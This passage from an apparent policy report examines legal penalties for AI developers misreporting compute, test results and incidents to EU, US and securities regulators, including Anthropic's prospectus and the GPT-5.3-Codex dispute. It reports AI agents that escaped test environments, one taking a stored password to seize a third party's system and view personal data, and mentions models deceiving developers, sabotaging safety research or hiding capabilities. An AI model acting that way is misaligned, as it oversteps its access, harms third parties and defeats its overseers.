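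Dialogues with the AI Office are probably faster than formal requests and may get franker answers, but it is less clear whether a developer can be fined for lying in them. Article 101 mentions incorrect information in the same clause as formal requests under Article 91. A court could read the clause as covering any false information a developer supplies, or only false answers to formal requests. If it covers only formal requests, a developer could mislead the AI Office in a dialogue without risking a fine for the false statement itself.

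The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests, on August 24, 2026, under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, found them less simple than the title suggests. The title is also legally confusing, because Article 91 has no voluntary requests. Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although any answer it gives must be correct.

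Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the recipients. It emerged in October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems attacked outside organisations (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The AI Office had looked at the documents the two companies volunteered and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a fuller account in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

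In November, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The first question is a good test of Article 101. The Commission can compare the answer with incidents that victims and the companies have made public, but not with incidents that only the companies know about.

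Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents at all. One difficulty is that the duties apply to models a company places on the EU market, which may not include an agent that escapes from an internal test. A developer could challenge a request on that ground. If it answers instead, a false answer could still be punished, because the act lists supplying false information separately from breaking the underlying rules.

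*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, reports that by December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month. No fine under Article 101 is public. Article 101 and the implementing regulation do not expressly require the Commission to publish one, although the Commission normally announces its large fines. The Omnibus does require publication of the AI Office's penalty decisions about AI systems.

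The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what it receives. Before enforcement began, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report by the policy group Pour Demain that judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has since added a promise of adequate resources, but without a number. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

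### Three fines for misleading the Commission about mergers

There are no AI cases yet, so the best guide to how the Commission treats false answers is its record on mergers. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the Commission and answer its questions. Under the EU's Merger Regulation, the Commission can fine them up to 1% of turnover if they intentionally or negligently give incorrect or misleading information. Article 101 of the AI Act uses the same test of intent or negligence.

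When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission, first in the notification and then in reply to a request, that it couldn't reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed linking its users' phone numbers with Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, after giving the company credit for cooperating. The merger approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook did match the accounts.

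The Commission fined General Electric €52 million in 2019 for a false statement that the company corrected within weeks. In January 2017, while seeking approval to buy the blade maker LM Wind, GE said that it had no offshore wind turbine in development more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt one. The Commission then learned from a third party that GE was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. GE withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one in February, and the Commission approved the purchase in March.

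In the third case, the Commission let the German company Merck buy Sigma-Aldrich, a maker of laboratory chemicals, in 2015 on the condition that part of Sigma-Aldrich's business be sold to a competitor. Sigma-Aldrich gave incorrect or misleading information about iCap, an innovation project closely linked to that business, and so kept it out of the sale. The Commission appears to have learned of the project only after the approval, around the time that Honeywell, the buyer of that business, was taking it over. The Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in May 2021.

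| Company and year of fine | Fine | Share of the legal maximum | Share of the deal's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | €110 million | About 44% | About 0.6% of $19 billion |
| General Electric, 2019 | €52 million | About 5% | About 3.5% of $1.65 billion |
| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | €7.5 million | About a third | About 0.05% of $17 billion |

The shares are approximate because they depend on exchange rates and on which year's turnover counts. Sigma-Aldrich's maximum is the least certain, since Merck had owned the company for years by the time of the decision. The estimate uses Sigma-Aldrich's last annual sales as an independent company, about $2.8 billion.

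The Commission fined the three companies between 5% and 44% of the maximum. For the AI developer with €20 billion in turnover, the same range would mean a fine of €30 million to €264 million, against a maximum of €600 million. Three cases under a different law are weak evidence, and the Commission could fine the first AI company it catches more heavily to deter others. But the AI Act's higher maximum doesn't by itself mean that fines will come near it. The delays also matter, because Sigma-Aldrich's fine came about six years after its false statements, and an AI model of that age would be long obsolete.

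The Commission caught Facebook after WhatsApp announced the feature, and GE because a third party knew about the turbine. Both companies had hidden something that they eventually had to show to customers. A false claim about an AI model's abilities might similarly come out once people use the model. Since July 2026, companies that build products on another developer's model have had an official channel for complaints, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They could report missing documentation or a safeguard that doesn't work. They would not know how many days the developer had spent on reinforcement learning, so a complaint about that would have to come from inside the developer, perhaps through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

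## When is a false answer to the US federal government a crime?

A US federal court can send someone to prison for a false answer under section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the general law against lying to the federal government. The law isn't specific to AI and applies equally to grant applications and statements to the FBI. The European Commission can fine a company for a false answer, but it can't send anyone to prison.

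### What a prosecutor has to prove

To win a conviction, the prosecutor must prove to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that the statement was false and material, that the speaker made it knowingly and wilfully, and that it concerned a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction.

As well as spoken lies, 18 U.S.C. § 1001 bans using a document that one knows contains a materially false statement, and hiding a material fact by a trick or scheme.

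To be material, a statement must have been capable of influencing an agency's decision, according to Legal Realist's *False Statements (18 U.S.C. § 1001)*. The test would probably be much the same in California. Under § 1001, the agency doesn't have to have believed the lie. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the jury decides whether a statement is material.

The speaker's state of mind is usually the hardest part to prove. "Knowingly" means that the person knew the statement was false. The Justice Department accepts that "wilfully" means the person also knew it was unlawful to make the statement. The law firm Eisner Gorin explains that the section doesn't cover false statements made by accident or in good faith. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough either. The company with the faulty dashboard is therefore at less legal risk under this section than under California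 or EU law, even if two of its engineers had complained about the dashboard for weeks.

Jurisdiction is easy to establish when a company sends a figure to the Commerce Department for one of the department's own studies. The same figure in a blog post, or in a filing that goes only to California, would normally fall outside section 1001.

### Five years or $500,000

An individual can get up to five years in prison, or eight in cases involving terrorism or certain other crimes. Section 3571 of the U.S. Code (2011) sets the usual maximum fine for a felony, including a section 1001 offence, at $500,000 for an organisation. The equivalent for an individual is $250,000, according to a Justice Department manual (2024). The maximum for a company is half the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53, although prosecutors can charge several false statements separately.

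A court can impose a larger fine if the crime made or cost someone money, up to twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss, whichever is greater. If a false figure let a company release a model a month early, and the company earned $100 million from it in that month, the fine could reach $200 million.

That would be difficult to achieve for a false compute total. The prosecutor would have to show that the money came from the lie and not from a good model. Since *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), a jury has to find any fact that raises the maximum fine, again beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge can also drop the alternative if working out the gain would complicate or prolong sentencing too much. For most false reports about AI, $500,000 is the realistic maximum for each count, so the threat of prison probably matters more to the people who sign them. (A company that lies to get paid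 by the government may also face the False Claims Act, a civil law under which insiders can sue.)

### Surveys that companies have to answer

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey companies about their ability to supply the armed forces. The bureau planned for 28,000 respondents a year in a 2025 notice, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*.

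The Bureau of Industry and Security must first define a survey's purpose and check that no other agency can supply adequate data. The White House budget office then reviews the questions, as the Federal Register (2015) describes. Under the bureau's posted rules, anyone who receives a survey must answer it completely and on time unless the bureau grants an exemption, and a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse them from answering.

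If a company refuses, the bureau can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison and, under the act, a fine of up to $10,000. But an organisation can be fined up to $200,000 for an offence of this grade, because section 3571 applies the greatest of several amounts.

Prosecutors would charge a false answer under section 1001, which allows up to five years in prison. The survey is plainly a federal matter, and a company official typically has to certify that the answers are complete and correct "to the best of the person's knowledge". That wording gives a company a reason to pick a signer who knows little. Courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but a vice president who simply never asked about reinforcement learning would be hard to convict.

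It makes sense for the law to punish lying more heavily than refusing. But the bureau may never notice a false survey, whereas it notices a missing one at once. It also keeps the answers confidential, so rivals and journalists can't check them. The power to inspect premises could partly make up for this. Federal inspectors, unlike European ones, could enter a data center in Texas and read the logs, with a court order if the company objected.

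### The AI survey of 2024

In Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to use this power on AI. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would have to report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to report each cluster's location and computing power.

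On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning to develop such models. Boak (2024) reported on the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the reporting quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

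Chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding a third. SB 53 does not specify whether each such step counts as one operation or two, but the draft counted it as two. A company that counted it as one would halve its total.

The draft's definition of training was less successful. "Training or training run" meant any process by which a model learns from data, including pretraining and later fine-tuning. But the threshold applied to "any" training run, and the draft didn't say to add the runs together. A company could therefore argue that pretraining and reinforcement learning were separate runs, each below 10^26. The bureau probably didn't intend this. SB 53 avoids the problem by expressly adding later training to the original run.

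President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule. It would have become section 702.7 of the survey regulations, but in August 2026 *15 CFR Part 702* still ended at section 702.6.

The revocation ended the instruction to survey AI companies, but the bureau still has the power to do so under the Defense Production Act. It could send AI developers a new survey under its existing rules, without new legislation.

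Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, and a House bill would extend them to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The draft text of a stopgap funding law, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. Trump signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If Congress lets the act lapse, section 705 extends its information-gathering power for another two years, though a company might dispute whether that covers new studies.

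### What companies tell Washington now

As of December 2026, no mandatory federal survey of AI developers is publicly known, and no federal rule requires them to report training compute. An agency investigating a particular company can still demand answers from it. The main arrangement is voluntary and comes from an executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026. He had pulled an earlier version over worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

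The order sets up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. Because the order selects models by cyber capability, a developer might complete the process without stating a compute total.

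Companies may feel less free to decline than the framework's wording suggests. Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear in late July whether the framework was truly voluntary. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a developer that stays out could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The government also has other ways to apply pressure. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. A false statement in a licence application could also be a crime.

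One report, AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), describes an October 9 announcement that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents, with no stated penalties. AiSeek is a news aggregator, and a claim this important needs a better source. Even if the report is right, the duty covers incidents and not compute.

Broader duties are still proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, but had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, wants any deal to make developers work with government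 experts to verify and test models.

Section 1001 covers voluntary statements. Nothing in its text limits it to answers that the law compels, and in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984) the Supreme Court applied it to a man who had phoned the FBI, unprompted, and falsely reported that his wife had been kidnapped. A developer that volunteers a false test result to the Commerce Department therefore exposes its staff to the same five-year maximum sentence as one that lies in a mandatory survey.

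Leaving something out carries much less legal risk when reporting is voluntary. Courts generally treat concealment as a crime under section 1001 only if the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. David Safavian, an official at the General Services Administration, left out relevant facts when he asked his agency's ethics office whether he could accept a flight from the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out his convictions for concealment because seeking advice voluntarily had not obliged him to disclose everything. By the same reasoning, a developer in a voluntary program could show the government its reassuring results and withhold the worrying ones, as long as everything it said was true.

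### Reporting 9 × 10^25

Suppose a company pretrains a model for 105 days on the 25,000 H100 chips of the earlier example, which takes 9 × 10^25 operations. Another 20 days of reinforcement learning add 1.7 × 10^25, for a total of 1.07 × 10^26. The Commerce Department asks about the model's training compute, and the company answers 9 × 10^25. Whether that answer is false depends on exactly what the department asked.

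| What the department asked for | The company's defence | Can a prosecutor prove the answer false? |
|---|---|---|
| The compute used to train the model, with no definition | "Training" can mean pretraining | Probably not |
| The compute of the largest "training run", as the 2024 draft defined it | Reinforcement learning was a separate run | Probably not |
| The sum of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The wording offers none | Yes, with the logs |

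The first two defences are strong because the prosecutor has to rule them out, and the company doesn't have to show that its reading is the best one. In *United States v. Whiteside* (2002), a federal appeals court reversed the convictions of two hospital executives who had classified loan interest in a way that brought in more Medicare money. No rule clearly required a different classification. The court held that when the truth of a statement depends on how the law is interpreted, the government must prove the statement false under every reasonable interpretation.

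An unclear rule also makes intent harder to prove. Even if a court decided that "training" must include reinforcement learning, the prosecutor would still have to show that someone at the company knew this when giving the answer. As under SB 53, a lawyers' memo would help the company only if it came before the answer. A manager's message asking staff to drop reinforcement learning from the count "so we stay under" would be good evidence of a crime, as would an investor presentation that gave the total as 1.07 × 10^26.

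The company could also dispute materiality. Under the 2024 draft, whether it had to file quarterly reports would have depended on the total, at least if the bureau added the stages together. The June 2026 order sets no compute threshold, so the company could argue that the missing 16% couldn't have affected any decision. The prosecutor would need an official to explain how the department used the figure, such as to choose which models to test first.

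An ambiguous answer can still lead to a conviction. Safavian had told the ethics office that Abramoff did no business with the agency, and he argued that this was true in the technical sense contracting officials use. The appeals court said he should have been able to call experts on the point, but a second jury convicted him of making false statements.

The department could remove most of the ambiguity by asking for the number of chips, the days and the utilisation for each stage of training, including any use of older models to write training text. Its survey rules already treat a combined total as noncompliant if the survey asked for the parts. Someone would still have to find the 20 days of reinforcement learning in the logs. But to hide them, the company would have to enter zero for "reinforcement learning", which its lawyers could hardly defend as an interpretation of the word "training".

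## What does a stock market listing add to the risk of reporting falsely?

A false figure in a federal survey would realistically cost a company at most $500,000 per count. If the same figure misled public shareholders, they can sue for their losses, possibly billions of dollars, without waiting for a prosecutor. Until 2026 the risk of such suits mattered little for the specialist AI developers, which had raised nearly all their money from venture capital and private share sales. *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), a post on a law journal's blog, points out that raising money privately spared them the disclosure duties that come with registering shares for sale to the public.

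Anthropic took on those duties in November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in all, and trading on Nasdaq began on November 19. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been public companies for years, so securities law already applied to what they tell investors about their models. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which Axios expected to list before Anthropic (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). OpenAI still appears to be privately held.

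The law probably has less effect on big corporate groups. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a misstated test result for one Gemini model matters much less to its shareholders than the same error about Claude would to Anthropic's.

### An honest mistake in the prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. SEC staff review the prospectus but don't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

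Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about false statements than any other law described so far. It lets buyers of the registered shares sue if the registration statement was materially wrong on the day it took effect, or left out a fact that it needed to include. They don't have to prove that anyone lied or was careless, and they usually don't have to show that they read the statement. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't. If a material figure from the faulty dashboard went into a prospectus, the engineers' honest belief in it would not protect the company.

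The damages have a formula:

damages per share = price paid (at most the offering price) − value when the investor sues, or the sale price if the investor sold earlier

If Anthropic's prospectus contained a false safety claim and the share price fell from $100 to $70 when the truth came out, a buyer who paid $83 and kept the share could claim $13. Across all 1.127 billion shares, that comes to $14.7 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes. If the price fell from $150 to $90 instead, the buyer could claim nothing, because the share would still be worth more than $83.

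Many investors also can't sue under Section 11. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares in an unregistered private sale, so Section 11 doesn't cover those purchases. When they sell those shares to outsiders, the shares generally convert into the ordinary kind that trades on Nasdaq. The Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that investors must trace their own shares to the registration statement, which gets harder for later buyers as unregistered shares enter the market. Buyers must also sue within one year of when they discovered the error or should have, and within three years of the offering.

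### Statements after the listing

Section 11 covers what was in the registration statement on November 18, 2026. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, is the main law for everything Anthropic has told investors since. It bans materially misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, whoever makes them and wherever they appear.

Investors who sue under it have to prove much more:

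- Someone at the company knew the statement was misleading or, in most courts, was reckless about it.
- The statement was material.
- The investors relied on it. Courts presume this for widely traded shares, because the price reflects what the company has said in public.
- They lost money because of it, which usually means that the price fell when the truth came out.

Intent is again hard to prove. Since 1995, investors have had to include facts that strongly suggest intent in their complaint, before they can demand internal documents. Their lawyers therefore look for former employees who will talk. The SEC can sue without proving that investors relied on the false statement or lost money because of it, and it can pay insiders for tips that lead to large penalties.

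Private companies are subject to Rule 10b-5 too. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that contract workers made the purchases and that the true automation rate was effectively zero. A listing adds Section 11, regular reports to the SEC and a public share price, which makes it much easier for a large group of investors to show a loss.

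### Which AI reports the law reaches

Most of what outsiders know about a model's safety comes from documents that no securities law requires. These include system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards, and safety frameworks such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them. Companies normally state in a prospectus that the contents of their websites are not part of it, so Section 11 does not cover safety documents published there.

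Rule 10b-5 can still apply. A federal appeals court held in *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998) that drug advertisements in medical journals could mislead investors, because analysts might use such technical material to value the company. Analysts also study system cards to value AI companies.

| Where the false statement appears | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Yes | Yes, with intent |
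| Annual or quarterly report | Only if a later offering includes it | Yes, with intent |
| System card, transparency report, safety framework or blog post | Normally no | Probably, if investors use it |
| Confidential summary of internal-use risks for California's Office of Emergency Services | No | Hardly ever, since investors never see it |

Rule 10b-5 may cover more false claims about training compute than SB 53 does. Kaplan's statement that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations came 15 days after trading began. Nothing suggests that it was false. If a listed company made a false claim of this kind, a California court might decide that it wasn't about catastrophic risk. But investors have a reason to care, because a developer that needs less compute can spend less, so a false claim about a whole year's models could be material.

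Reporting 9.4 × 10^25 operations for one model instead of 1.03 × 10^26 probably isn't material to investors. The error is 9%, and the legal duties the company avoided by reporting the lower figure would cost little relative to a large company's finances. Investors' best argument would be SEC guidance from 1999, under which even a small error in a company's accounts can be material if it affects compliance with regulation. It is very uncertain whether a court would extend that to a count of operations.

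### Vague assurances

Courts dismiss fraud claims based on puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court found that the health insurer Cigna's statements about its commitment to integrity and compliance were puffery, even though the company had serious compliance failures.

Much of what AI companies publish about safety is as general as that. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company claimed to have the "strongest safeguards", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. An investor would struggle to prove that phrase false. Anthropic also pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, which is a statement of fact that would be false if the tests hadn't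 taken place.

Publishing numbers is riskier still for the company. Massey Energy, a coal producer, told investors that its injury rate was lower than the industry's. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that Massey had undercounted injuries. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. A developer that published a false pass rate on a weapons test would be in much the same position if its share price fell.

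Securities law gives opinions and promises extra protection. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), a sincere opinion such as "we believe the risk is low" can mislead only if it contains a false fact or leaves out something important about its basis, such as the fact that the company never ran the tests. Since 1995 federal law has also shielded predictions that come with meaningful warnings, except those made in an initial public offering. These rules, like SB 53, favour vaguely worded frameworks over specific ones.

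### What Anthropic told its investors

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page prospectus. These risks include misaligned models that undermine the company's own safety research, a declining ability to measure how aligned the models are, and an AI disaster too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to develop biological or chemical weapons.

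Anthropic also disclosed that it delayed pretraining its next frontier model for more than a month to better protect its model weights, and that four models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, after an error left the environment connected to the internet. One found a stored password, took control of a third party's system and viewed someone's personal data. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) also reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, and warned that courts haven't settled whether AI is a product or a service, which affects how much the company could owe for harm. Anthropic also warns of a political backlash against its stance on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO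 filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

This candour has a legal reason as well as any moral one. A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network Google+ had exposed users' data. It did not disclose this, and its parent company, Alphabet, stated in quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court revived the shareholders' suit in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from such cases, because Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

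Readers still disagree about how frank the filing is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Nolan calls the same warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both descriptions fit, because securities law gives a company good reason to list every danger but little reason to say how likely each one is. A broad warning can only help in a later lawsuit, while a test result could turn out to be wrong. Even general statements can create legal risk. Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as quoted by Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

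A developer often faces less risk under Rule 10b-5 if it publishes no result for a test than if it publishes a wrong one. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can sue under the rule over an omission only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

### Exaggerated AI claims so far

The SEC's first cases over false claims about AI were small. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. They had misled clients rather than shareholders, so the SEC relied on the law for investment advisers.

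Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025 without a fine, because the company had cooperated and was in poor financial shape.

Tesla shareholders sued the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, accusing them of exaggerating how safe and capable Tesla's self-driving software was. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in September 2024, partly because many of the statements were predictions.

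Delphia and Presto were easier to catch than a developer that subtly distorts a test result would be. Whether a product uses AI, or whether a person in a call centre takes the order, is a simple question, and many people know the answer. None of these cases depended on a frontier model's test results or training compute.

### What executives sign and what auditors check

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have evaluated the company's procedures for getting important information to the people who write it. Under section 906, executives who certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements face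 up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they act wilfully.

These certificates cover the reports to the SEC, so a certificate can still be true if a system card gives a false biology test result that the annual report doesn't repeat. The required procedures cover a little more. In 2023 the game publisher Activision Blizzard paid the SEC $35 million, partly because it had no procedures for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct, even though it had warned investors that it might fail to keep staff. By the same logic, the SEC could penalise an AI developer that warns of dangerous models but has no system for getting incident reports to its executives.

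A listed company also needs an annual audit by an independent accounting firm. The auditors give an opinion on the accounts and read the rest of the annual report for contradictions with those accounts. They don't rerun safety tests, and the audit doesn't require them to read system cards.

Auditors do look at spending on chips and cloud services, but the accounts don't show which model the chips were training, which is what the imaginary company lied about. The ten days of reinforcement learning it left out used 6 million chip-hours on its 25,000 chips and cost $12 million, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The company really did spend that money and would record it correctly. The sum is also small by the rough guide auditors often use for what is material, about half a percent of revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and half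 a percent of that one quarter is $84 million.

### Danger that doesn't move the share price

Securities law protects investors from losing money through deception. Suppose a listed developer reports that its model failed a set of bioweapons tests when it passed several. An insider reveals this a year later, and the share price doesn't move, because customers don't care and the model is selling well. The public was in more danger than it knew, but the shareholders have no loss to recover. The SEC could still sue, but it would have to show that the result was important to investors, and the company's best evidence against that would be the unchanged share price.

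If a disaster follows, the share price will probably fall and shareholders can sue. Any settlement goes to investors, and people hurt in the disaster have to bring their own claims under other laws. Chakravorti makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's prospectus, where harms to other people appear only as possible costs to the company.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the public's interests alongside its shareholders', but this makes less difference than one might expect. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of its stock sue to enforce that balance. Anyone else, including a person endangered by a misreported model, has no such right and would have to rely on those shareholders to sue.

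## What has happened when AI companies were accused of misreporting?

By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly found that a frontier developer misreported the risks of its models. Governments had acted on only some of the accusations made over the previous year, most of which were against OpenAI.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous sentence

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists it as the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, meaning, for example, that it might automate a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.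 OpenAI therefore couldn't rule it out and chose the cautious rating.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, a High rating calls for extra safeguards. Some are meant to stop people from misusing the model, and others to stop the model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the second group of safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53 by not following its own framework.

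OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had already given this reading in the system card. It concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

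OpenAI assumed that the model had the cyber ability because it couldn't rule it out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because the substitute tests hadn't shown any. The second assumption meant that it didn't have to apply the disputed safeguards. There may be good technical reasons for treating the two abilities differently, but the system card also describes a model that can take on "long-running tasks" and is proficient in autonomous cyber operations. Neither description proves long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, but a prosecutor would cite both as evidence.

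Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler agreed, according to the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

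In court, the ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of misleading the public about its compliance than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, so a published interpretation is a decent defence against the first charge. The exception doesn't cover the second, so a judge would have to decide what the framework required. California courts interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Although a safety framework isn't a contract, the state could argue that the same principle should apply to a company that writes its own rules.

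No court has had to decide this. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and ten months later there is no public finding or penalty.

### More broken promises, according to the Midas Project

A week after the Codex release, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google promises to run new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the older evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run additional safety tests. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running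 on the new model all along, which only Google's staff and records could confirm or rule out.

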